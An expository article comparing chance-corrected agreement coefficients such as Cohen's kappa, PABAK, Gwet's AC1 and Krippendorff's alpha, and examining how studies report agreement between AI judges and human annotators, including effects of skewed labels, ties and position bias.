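Most coefficients proposed in place of kappa keep its formula, $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, and change only $p_e$, the estimate of chance agreement. The best known are PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Researchers use them because they stay high when one label is rare, but they can also be high when neither rater has looked at the items.

The newer coefficients have not displaced the older ones. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Krippendorff's alpha still dominates communication research and Cohen's kappa still dominates most other fields, although complaints about their paradoxes have grown since 2013.

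### Chance fixed by the number of labels

In 1954, six years before kappa, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published a coefficient called S. Its baseline describes raters who choose evenly among the available labels, so with $q$ labels two of them match $1/q$ of the time:

$$S = \frac{p_o - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}$$

With two labels, S is $2p_o - 1$. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin reached the same expression in 1993 by setting their prevalence and bias indices to zero in kappa, which makes chance agreement 1/2. They called the result the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK.

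PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. Agreement of 90% gives 0.80 and agreement of 82% gives 0.64, whatever the mix of labels. A rare label therefore can't lower it, but reporting PABAK alongside raw agreement adds no information.

S also depends on labels that nobody uses. Two judges who agree on 90 of 100 answers have an S of 0.80 if the only options are "safe" and "unsafe". Adding an "unsure" option that neither judge picks raises S to 0.85. With ten options in total, S is 0.89 for the same 100 pairs of labels.

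Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, also objects that S is zero when two raters agree on half the items, because he thinks that much agreement should count for something. This isn't convincing with two labels, since two people tossing coins would agree just as often. Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* gives a better objection, that a fixed baseline of one half can exceed the amount of guessing the data suggest.

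### AC1 and the idea that only some labels are guesses

Kilem Gwet, a statistical consultant, developed AC1 in the early 2000s. The handbook chapter starts from the observation that doctors usually diagnose textbook cases correctly and guess, if at all, on the hard ones. Only agreement that involves a guess should therefore count as chance agreement. If one could find and remove every item on which the raters agreed by luck, AC1 would be the share of the remaining items on which they agree.

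The difficulty is to estimate how many guesses there were. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, set out the derivation for two labels. Let $R$ be the event that at least one of the two raters guesses on an item. Gwet models a guess as the toss of a fair coin, so the raters agree on half of these items and $p_e = P(R)/2$. Nobody can observe $P(R)$. Gwet approximates it from the mean marginal $m$, the average share of items to which the two raters give one of the labels. The product $m(1-m)$ has its maximum, 0.25, when the raters use both labels equally often, and he takes the ratio to that maximum as the estimate:

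$$P(R) \approx \frac{m(1-m)}{0.25} = 4m(1-m) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_e = 2m(1-m)$$

For $q$ labels, with $\pi_k$ the mean share of label $k$, the general form is

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

The prevalence index makes it easy to compare the baselines for two labels.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement, $p_e$ |
|---|---|
| Scott's pi | $(1 + PI^2)/2$ |
| Cohen's kappa | $(1 + PI^2 - BI^2)/2$ |
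| PABAK | $1/2$ |
| AC1 | $(1 - PI^2)/2$ |

As one label becomes rarer, kappa's baseline rises, PABAK's stays the same and AC1's falls. Gwet calculates the effect on the coefficients for two raters with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, who agree on 82% of the items at every base rate.

| Base rate | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
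| 5% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

He considers AC1's behavior the sensible one. If both raters are accurate, he argues, their reliability should be high whether the trait is rare or common. If they are better at recognizing negatives than positives, it should be higher when positives are rare. He says that kappa has neither property, which slightly overstates the problem. In his table for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, kappa is 0.31 when 10% of the items are positive and 0.22 when 90% are, although it peaks in between at 0.50. AC1 also removes the second paradox. It is 0.27 for the pair of raters who favored the same label and 0.21 for the pair with opposed marginals, while kappa ranks the two pairs in the opposite order.

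The two accurate judges can be used to test the approximation for $P(R)$. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer behaves like one that reads 80% of the answers correctly and tosses a coin for the rest. At least one of two such judges would toss a coin on $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the answers. By Gwet's definition, chance agreement is then 0.18 and AC1 should be 0.78 at every base rate. The formula gives 0.78 only when almost all the answers are safe. At a base rate of 50%, it sets $P(R)$ to 1, as if every answer had involved a guess, and gives an AC1 of 0.64.

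The formula in effect treats every use of the rarer label as the result of a coin toss. This is exactly right if no answer is truly unsafe, and becomes less accurate as unsafe answers become more common. AC1 is therefore most accurate, under its own model, for the skewed samples in which people most want to use it. This is an advantage, but it depends on guesses being fifty-fifty.

In 1990, Mikel Aickin had already built a different coefficient on the idea of easy and hard items. It is also called alpha but is unrelated to Krippendorff's. It is the share of all items on which both raters agree for a reason, and is estimated iteratively. Shankar and Bangdiwala found that it behaves much more like kappa than AC1 does. For the 85/5/5/5 table, kappa is 0.44, Aickin's alpha is 0.68 and AC1 is 0.88. Because Aickin's alpha and AC1 rest on the same idea, much of AC1's high value must come from how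 Gwet estimates the number of guesses.

Like S, AC1 is sensitive to unused labels. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked four sentences for 31 types of media bias, making a yes-or-no decision on each type. AC1 was 0.90, PABAK 0.83 and the pooled coefficient, which works like Fleiss' kappa, 0.23. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 types. Without those, AC1 drops to 0.65 and PABAK to 0.52, while the pooled coefficient is unchanged. If the annotators considered all 31 types, their agreement that 20 were absent is informative. But they made so few marks on the four sentences that they had little room to disagree. Given how often they used each type, AC1 over all 31 types would have been at least 0.83 even if their marks had matched as badly as possible.

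### AC2 for ordered labels

AC2 extends AC1 to ratings on a scale by giving partial credit for near misses. Each pair of labels has a weight $w_{kl}$, which is 1 for a match and lower for labels that are further apart. If $p_{kl}$ is the share of items that rater A labels $k$ and rater B labels $l$, then

$$p_o = \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{kl} \qquad\qquad p_e = \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}}{q(q-1)}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

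If only exact matches earn credit, the weights sum to $q$ and AC2 reduces to AC1. In one of the handbook's examples, where the raters match exactly on 62% of the items, weighting raises Gwet's coefficient from 0.50 to 0.82 and Krippendorff's alpha from 0.48 to 0.75. Because the weights matter this much, Gwet insists that researchers define them before the study.

AC2 can overstate agreement in the same way as AC1, and by more. Suppose two judges score answers from 0 to 2 without reading them, each giving a 2 at random nine times out of ten and a 1 otherwise. With the usual quadratic weights, scores one point apart count as 0.75 of a match. Weighted agreement is 0.955 and AC2's $p_e$ is 0.18, so AC2 is 0.95, while weighted kappa is zero.

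### Two judges that read nothing

If two judges independently label answers at random, each calling 95% safe and 5% unsafe, they both say "safe" on 0.95² = 90.25% of the answers and "unsafe" on another 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Kappa is zero because its chance agreement, calculated from the same label rates, is also 90.5%. PABAK is 0.81. AC1's chance agreement is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095)/0.905, or about 0.90.

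| Share of answers each judge calls safe at random | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 68.0% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In simulations by Menzner and Leidner, annotators who drew their labels at random got an average AC1 of 0.53 and a PABAK of 0.36, which match the values in the 80% row.

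The random judges in the 90% row have the same PABAK and AC1, to two decimals, as the two accurate judges had at a base rate of 1%, even though the accurate judges could recognize nine unsafe answers in ten and the random judges have read nothing. The two pairs produce almost the same table. In 10,000 answers, the accurate judges agree in flagging 180 and the random judges agree in flagging 100, while exactly one judge flags 1,800 in either case. Kappa differs between the pairs, but only slightly, at 0.07 for the accurate judges and zero for the random ones.

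AC1 can be high even when raters agree less than chance would predict. Vach and Gerke describe two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of the items and never say "no" to the same one. They agree on 80% of the items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also be strongly negative when the labels are unrelated. If two judges label answers at random, one saying "safe" 90% of the time and the other 10%, they agree on 18% of the answers and AC1 is −0.64. So unlike a kappa of zero, an AC1 of zero does not indicate that the raters' labels are unrelated.

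Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the matching marginals. B also resists the first paradox but has the same weakness. It is 0.90 for the two judges that answer "safe" at random 95% of the time, and 0.25 for two that choose each label at random half the time.

### Are the paradoxes defects?

Much of the dispute comes from two different uses of $p_e$. Kappa's $p_e$ works as a benchmark: the agreement of an imaginary pair of raters who know nothing about the items but use each label as often as the real pair do. Gwet wants $p_e$ to estimate how many of the real pair's agreements were luck.

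The handbook chapter objects that kappa's $p_e$ is valid only if all the ratings are independent, which nobody expects of two people who have examined the same patients. This is a sound argument against using $p_e$ to estimate luck, since two doctors who agree on 90 healthy patients have not obviously been lucky 82 times. But it doesn't rule out using $p_e$ as a benchmark, because a benchmark isn't a description of what the real raters did. Gwet also holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, and Zec and colleagues note that AC1's cannot. The limit follows from his model of a guess as a fair coin toss. However, judges with a strong habit of saying "safe" will agree far more than half the time without reading anything.

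Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 measures something else and does not repair kappa. They point out that $2m(1-m)$ is also the rate at which two independent raters with equal marginals would *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. They leave open whether AC1 has a separate role, but they object to reviewers who criticize researchers for using kappa and urge them to switch to AC1. In their view, this practice makes poor rating schemes look better than they are.

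Other critics fault every coefficient. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) examined the assumptions behind 22 measures of agreement, counting 18 that adjust for chance and four that don't. Taken literally, each chance baseline describes odd behavior. Under S, raters choose evenly among the labels on the form. Under kappa, they decide beforehand what share of the answers to call unsafe, then assign labels blindly. Under AC1, they toss coins on some answers, and the number of tosses depends on how evenly they use the labels. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a later rejoinder, says that Krippendorff's alpha makes more such assumptions than any other index and produces more paradoxes as a result.

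Krippendorff rejected this, and blamed most of the supposed paradoxes on "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". He argued that one cannot tell from data with hardly any variation whether raters are reliable. He explained an alpha of zero as the result of observers either being unable to tell the units apart or drawing their labels at random. On this view, a value near zero does not necessarily mean that the raters are bad.

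The judges that read nothing illustrate his point. Suppose a second pair of judges is given a set in which every answer is safe. They read 90% of the answers correctly and toss a coin for the other 10%. Each judge independently calls 5% of the answers unsafe, so their expected table is identical to that of the judges who say "safe" at random 95% of the time. Kappa is zero and AC1 is 0.90 for both pairs. On Gwet's model, that AC1 is right for the careful judges, but it is badly wrong for the random ones. No formula that uses only the table can tell the two pairs apart, but adding a few answers known to be unsafe would quickly do so.

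The critics answered that Krippendorff had changed what he meant by reliability. *Do not force agreement* (2016) recalls that he once treated intercoder reliability and intercoder agreement as synonyms. The dispute is partly about a word, but the choice of meaning affects how to read the coefficient. A value of −0.05 for raters who agree on 90 items out of 100 is absurd if reliability means agreement, but fair if it means the ability to tell items apart, because the raters never chose the rare label together. The ability to tell items apart seems much closer to what a researcher needs to know about a judge whose job is to find rare harms. It matters less when raters only have to confirm that a set of answers is uniformly safe, but then the raw counts are more useful than any of the coefficients.

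### Is AC1 more stable?

Many researchers recommend AC1 for the more practical reason that it varies less between samples. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022) in which AC1 often had lower sampling variance than several versions of kappa, and which led them to recommend it for small, skewed samples.

The result is not in doubt, but it follows largely from the algebra. Kappa's denominator approaches zero when one label dominates, while AC1's is never below 0.5. For the 85/5/5/5 table, the standard error is about 0.17 for kappa, 0.04 for AC1 and 0.03 for raw agreement. A coefficient that stays close to raw agreement is similarly stable, but it also fails to reveal when raters ignore the rare label.

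The most cited comparison on real data, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), shows both effects. Pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders in 67 patients. Across twelve diagnoses and the four pairs of raters with enough patients to analyze, kappa ranged from 0 to 1 and AC1 from 0.75 to 1. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who included Gwet, conclude that AC1 is superior because it changed little with prevalence and stayed close to percentage agreement.

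In their tables, all four comparisons with a kappa of 0 had only eight or ten patients, and in each, one clinician had diagnosed the disorder in a single patient and the other in none. AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89 in these comparisons, although the clinicians never agreed that a patient had the disorder. A reader can learn almost nothing from either coefficient in samples this small, but the high AC1 looks much more like a finding.

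Testing coefficients against a known true value requires first deciding what counts as chance agreement, which is the question in dispute. Gwet ran such tests in simulations in 2008 and found AC1 less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he took the true value from the model behind AC1, so AC1 could be expected to come closer to it. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability as true agreement without chance agreement.

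### Kappa's verbal scale does not fit AC1

Wongpakaran and colleagues also applied the Landis and Koch scale to AC1. For one pair of clinicians, agreement on schizoid personality disorder was "moderate" by kappa (0.57) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.75). *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, an assessment of Norway's register of tonsil surgery, also applies the scale to both coefficients, and relies on AC1 and raw agreement where AC1 and kappa differ.

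Landis and Koch's cut-offs were arbitrary even for kappa, but unrelated labels at least give a kappa of zero whatever the marginals. Their AC1 depends on the marginals. Two judges that label items at random will reach "substantial" agreement if they both label about 83% of items "safe", and "almost perfect" agreement from about 91%. An AC1 of 0.78 may be well above what such judges would get on a balanced sample but no higher than what they would get on a skewed one, so no single set of cut-offs could work for AC1.

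Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) say in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that applying kappa's scale to AC1 is inappropriate and that the two values cannot be compared. For the same reason, Vach and Gerke object to meta-analyses that pool them. AC1 has no accepted scale of its own. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a 2025 study of baby teeth, notes this and reports both AC1 and kappa.

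### Choosing a coefficient for AI evaluations

AI researchers who work with skewed labels have begun to omit kappa. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, present a benchmark that tests whether AI judges prefer answers merely because they display citations. Two people checked samples of the benchmark's answer pairs. The paper reports their raw agreement, PABAK and AC1, but not kappa, on the ground that kappa falls sharply when labels are skewed.

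| Sample | Pairs | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs expected to be equivalent | 200 | 92% | 0.840 | 0.918 |
| Pairs with a slight quality gap | 100 | 96% | 0.920 | 0.958 |
| Pairs with a moderate quality gap | 100 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first sample, both annotators chose "equivalent" for 183 pairs. They agreed on 92% of all pairs, or 184, so they agreed on only one of the other 17. Kappa is roughly 0.1. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether most of these pairs were equivalent, and the count of 183 is direct evidence that they were. But the labels are almost useless for finding the exceptions, and a reader would not guess this from an AC1 of 0.918.

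The PABAK in that row is also questionable, because the annotators chose from four labels and 0.840 comes from the formula for two. The formula for four labels gives 0.893. The AC1 value, however, is consistent with AC1's formula for four labels.

Zhao, Wang and Chen would have strengthened their paper by reporting kappa for the pairs with a quality gap, where it would have stayed high. Their main claim rests on the pairs with a moderate gap. The annotators agreed on every one of those pairs and used two different labels across them, so kappa is 1 however skewed the labels are. For the two quality-gap samples together, agreement was 98% and kappa would have been about 0.96.

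Since the skew was part of the benchmark's design, these researchers could have chosen their coefficients before collecting any labels. The greater risk is that someone calculates kappa, finds it low, and looks for a replacement. The result of that search is predictable from the formulas. With two labels and imperfect agreement, AC1 is never below PABAK, and PABAK is never below Scott's pi. Kappa exceeds AC1 only if $BI^2$ is more than twice $PI^2$, meaning that the raters differ sharply in how often they use a label that is not very rare. When one label is rare, switching from kappa to AC1 almost always raises the result, usually by a lot.

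The coding-agent benchmark of Do and colleagues shows how much difference this could make. The other coefficients can be calculated from the counts implied by its file-reading figures, in which the rarer label appears on 29 of 200 runs.

| Judge | Rare-label runs matched, of 29 | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23 or 24 | 96.5% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
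| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 85.0% | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

If Do and colleagues had switched to AC1 and kept the Landis and Koch scale, all three judges would have had "almost perfect" agreement with the humans, including one that matched none of the 29 runs. A judge that gave every run the common label would also have scored 0.83.

Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers name their main baseline model in advance, report raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside the resulting coefficient, and add at least one coefficient with a different baseline as a check. Geijer and colleagues similarly suggest using two or more measures, which should lead to the same conclusion. With a rare label, kappa and AC1 often won't, because their baselines move in opposite directions, and the gap between them then reflects the marginals more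 than the raters. For two raters and two labels, a simpler safeguard is to print the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate and compare kappa, PABAK, AC1 and the separate agreement on each label.

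## Comparing AI judges with human labels

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by having people label a sample of the same answers and counting how often the labels match. The match rate is often above 80%, while kappa for the same judge can be below 0.5. In the largest comparison so far, chance explains only about half of this difference. Most of the rest seems to come from ties, which the match rate leaves out and kappa includes.

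### An early case for Scott's pi

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used a deliberately easy task to argue for chance correction. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 judges (11 language models and two string-matching rules) marked the answers correct or incorrect against a list of reference answers. Individual human annotators matched the majority vote 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.96.

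Nearly all the judges also had high raw agreement with people, which made them hard to tell apart on that measure. Pi separated them much better. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers but had a pi of 0.59, while the best judge, Llama 3 70B, reached 0.88.

The paper also fits a model in which a judge assesses a share $P_c$ of the answers correctly and guesses on the rest. For all eight judges it lists, $P_c$ is within 0.04 of pi. The formulas predict roughly this result, because pi and kappa both equal $P_c$ when the guesses use the two labels in the same proportions as the human labels. Under this model, a pi of 0.59 means that the judge assessed about 59% of the answers correctly and guessed on the rest.

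Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an earlier version and switched to Scott's pi after learning of published criticisms of kappa. A better reason to use pi for their task is that, unlike kappa, it fully penalizes a judge for marking a different share of answers correct than humans do. That difference is exactly the error in a model's exam score, because the score is the share of its answers marked correct.

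When pi was above 0.80, the judges' scores were within 5 points of the human scores. Judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still be off by more than 10 points. A gap that large is possible only if the 90% is an average over several exam-takers, because on any one set of answers the score can't be off by more than the share of labels that differ.

However, a judge can rank models correctly without a high pi. A rule that only checked whether a reference answer appeared in the response had a pi of 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated 0.99 with the human ranking. A judge that is equally too strict with every model gives scores that are too low but still ranks the models correctly.

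Since then, chance correction has become more widely used than pi itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and lists agreement rates, Cohen's kappa and correlations among the commonly reported measures. Some researchers now also compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between people, which is more informative than a verbal scale. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa, given with a bootstrap interval, to the ten pairwise kappas among five annotators.

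These comparisons are often made with too little data. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people and 0.76 between people, and concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The 0.76 is based on 90 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.90.

Other studies have switched to coefficients that stay high when labels are skewed. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, counts a PABAK of 0.70 as strong agreement and accepts values from 0.60 to 0.69 if another chance-corrected measure supports them. With two labels, a PABAK of 0.70 is equivalent to 85% raw agreement. The other measure it names is AC1, which is never lower than PABAK, so this check always passes.

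### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, reports the largest comparison, which they ran in March and April 2026. They tested 21 judges released by nine providers between April 2024 and March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. They ran every judge at temperature 0 and switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could.

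On three benchmarks, the judges chose which of two answers was better. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Every judge's match rate exceeded its kappa on every benchmark. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench it ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points.

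The last column of the next table shows how much of the gap chance correction alone would produce with two equally common labels. In that case, $p_e$ is one half and the gap is $1-p_o$.

| Benchmark | Average match rate | Average kappa | Gap, in points | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 0.444 | 38.6 | 16.9 |
| JudgeBench | 0.791 | 0.554 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| RewardBench | 0.912 | 0.810 | 10.2 | 8.8 |

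Chance accounts for most of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but for less than half of it on MT-Bench.

For kappa with a fixed number of labels, balanced labels lower chance agreement, contrary to the paper's explanation that MT-Bench's balanced labels raise it. If people use $q$ labels equally often, $p_e$ is exactly $1/q$ whatever the judge does, and this is the lowest value possible for two raters with the same marginals. Going from two balanced labels to three lowers $p_e$ from 1/2 to 1/3, which narrows the gap for a given level of agreement.

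The researchers randomized the order of the answers, so RewardBench also does not have the "imbalanced binary labels" to which the paper attributes the benchmark's small gap. The gap is small because the judges matched the human labels more often, which leaves less disagreement for the correction to magnify.

### What happened to the ties

The match rate leaves out every pair that people called a tie. Kappa apparently includes these pairs, because Norman and colleagues list three labels for MT-Bench (A, B and tie), put chance agreement at about a third, and mention the exclusion only for the match rate.

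Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511 support this reading. If both figures covered the same items, kappa would be 0.698 with two balanced labels and 0.774 with three. For chance correction alone to lower 0.849 to 0.511, $p_e$ would have to be 0.69. About four in five winning answers would then have to be in the same position, but the paper describes the labels as balanced.

If $p_e$ is a third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of 67%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, reported a similar rate for GPT-4, which agreed with people on 66% of first-turn votes with ties included. Without ties, agreement was 85%. If $p_e$ is set to the paper's random baselines of 33% and 50%, kappa is about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without.

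A simple model shows how ties could produce the gap. Suppose people call a share $t$ of the pairs ties and divide the rest evenly between A and B. The judge never calls a tie, also uses A and B equally often, and matches people on a share $a$ of the pairs that have a winner. Then $p_o$ is $a(1-t)$, $p_e$ is $(1-t)/2$, and

$$\kappa = (2a-1)\,\frac{1-t}{1+t}$$

The factor $2a-1$ is what kappa would be without ties, and the fraction lowers it because the judge never calls a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 has a match rate of 0.843 and a kappa of 0.440, which is consistent with people calling 22% of the pairs ties. The same assumptions predict a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.423, which matches the value in the paper. Alpha is lower than kappa here because its chance correction makes no allowance for the judge's unused label.

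A tie share of 22% is plausible. When Zheng and colleagues compared human first-turn votes with each other, 479 of 721 comparisons remained after they removed ties. At least one vote was a tie in about a third of the comparisons, so between 17% and 34% of the votes were ties. Separate evidence suggests that AI judges avoid ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1, which is also one of the 21 judges, called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties.

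For the average judge on MT-Bench, chance correction alone would reduce the match rate from 0.83 to 0.66, which is 17 points of the 39-point gap. If the ties are put back before the correction, chance accounts for 18 to 22 points, depending on how often the judge calls ties. Either way, chance explains roughly half the gap. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but the claim that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 points is based on comparing figures for different sets of items.

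Ties also affect the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth of the 21 judges by match rate but thirteenth by kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest kappa and the smallest difference between kappa and alpha, so it probably called more ties than most judges. A high kappa on MT-Bench therefore partly reflects whether a judge calls a tie when two answers are equally good.

Whether to leave out ties depends on the use. If the judge only has to pick winners, pairs without a clear winner matter little. But leaving out ties can hide a judge's inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues asked each judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, an early Claude model agreed with people 84% of the time without ties and 53% with them. For GPT-4, the figures were 87% and 64%. Claude's 84% covers less than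 half of its comparisons, those in which it picked the same winner in both orders.

Most of the 21 judges' kappas, which range from 0.376 to 0.511, are "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but they are about as high as the kappas between human experts. On MT-Bench, experts agreed with each other on 63% of first-turn votes and 67% of second-turn votes when ties were counted. With a chance baseline of one third, this gives kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50.

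### Kappas from different label mixes

RewardBench is an extreme example of how kappa depends on the labels. The standard loading program puts every preferred answer in position A, so the human label is always "A". A judge that picks the preferred answer 95% of the time then has a $p_o$ of 0.95. Its $p_e$ is also 0.95, because the judge picks "A" 95% of the time and the label is always "A", so kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas no higher than 0.05 for this reason. After they randomized the positions, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 on the same pairs of answers.

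Less extreme differences can change which of two judges looks better. In *PreScam* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked whether predictions of a scammer's next actions covered the actions the scammer took, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 92.0% of 199 actions. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), Qwen screened papers for a literature review and agreed with a human on 90.6% of 53 decisions. GPT-4o-mini has the higher raw agreement but the lower kappa, at 0.774 compared with 0.781 for Qwen.

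The published figures are enough to work out the underlying counts. GPT-4o-mini matched the reviewer on 145 of 151 "yes" labels and 38 of 48 "no" labels. Qwen matched on 34 of 38 "yes" labels and 14 of 15 "no" labels. If the judges kept these rates while the share of "yes" labels changed, their kappas would be as follows.

| Share of human "yes" labels | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
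| 72% (Qwen's sample) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 76% (GPT-4o-mini's sample) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Qwen is clearly ahead on a balanced sample but behind when nine labels in ten are "yes", so we can't tell from the two published kappas which judge is better. They would be hard to compare anyway, because the tasks differ and Qwen's kappa is based on five disagreements.

Averages over tasks have the same problem. Do and colleagues give 0.30 as the average of Gemini's four kappas on coding-agent misbehavior, which range from −0.02 to 0.85.

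Comparing judges within one benchmark is safer, because they are all scored against the same human labels. But the order of the 21 judges varied greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Its fifth place was uncertain, because its kappa was only 0.03 higher than that of the judge in fifteenth place, and with 2,391 comparisons the 95% interval for a single kappa is about 0.03 either way.

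JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly than MT-Bench. The highest and lowest kappas were 0.60 apart on JudgeBench, compared with 0.135 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. Much of this is probably because JudgeBench's questions have objectively correct answers. When experts disagree about which answer is better, a stronger judge can't agree with them much more often than a weaker one.

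### Running the same judge again

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, a measure they call test-retest reliability. It averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest value, 0.992 on MT-Bench, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench items and 36.7% of the JudgeBench items.

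The paper calls this combination the "consistency-bias paradox" and defines it as test-retest reliability above 0.95 with position bias above 0.10. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer in position A is from one half. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash meet both criteria, with reported position biases of 0.192 and 0.125.

Those bias figures look about twice too large for the stated definition. If a judge calls no ties, a verdict that stays the same when the order is swapped gives each position one win. Only changed verdicts can move a position's share of wins away from one half, so changes on 18.9% of the items could raise it to 59.5% at most, a bias of 0.095. The published value is closer to the difference between the two positions' shares. Correcting the figures to match the stated definition would put both judges below the paper's threshold, but a judge whose choice depends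 on the order in almost a fifth of cases has a serious problem however the bias is defined.

High test-retest reliability also depends partly on the temperature setting. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A reliability figure from temperature 0 therefore does not apply to a judge run at a higher temperature.

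Rerunning a judge, swapping the answers and rewording the instructions all produce two sets of verdicts from the same judge, and kappa can compare them. If $P_{flip}$ is the share of verdicts that change, then $p_o$ is $1-P_{flip}$, and substituting this into the usual formula gives

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{P_{flip}}{1-p_e}$$

With $p_e$ at one half, Qwen's agreement with itself after the swap would be about 0.62 on MT-Bench and 0.27 on JudgeBench.

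Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, give this identity and point out a weakness in using kappa this way. They had judges label logs of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Then they reworded the policy, had three annotators confirm that its meaning was unchanged, and counted the changed verdicts. Some verdicts would have changed without the rewording, since identical reruns gave different verdicts in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons even at temperature 0. Kappa does not subtract this noise, so a low value may be unrelated to the wording.

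In the next table, the changes after rewording equal the rerun noise plus the excess that the paper reports. Kappa is again calculated with an assumed $p_e$ of one half.

| Judge | Changed by an identical rerun | Changed by rewording | Kappa, original against reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 0.84 |
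| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 0.83 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash have almost the same kappa for different reasons. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's changes would have happened without the rewording, while nearly all of Gemini's are due to it. Weng and colleagues therefore report the excess over the rerun rate. Kappa gives the same information if it is also calculated between identical reruns, where it is 0.86 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 for Gemini. The drop from these values to those in the last column is the excess divided by $1-p_e$.

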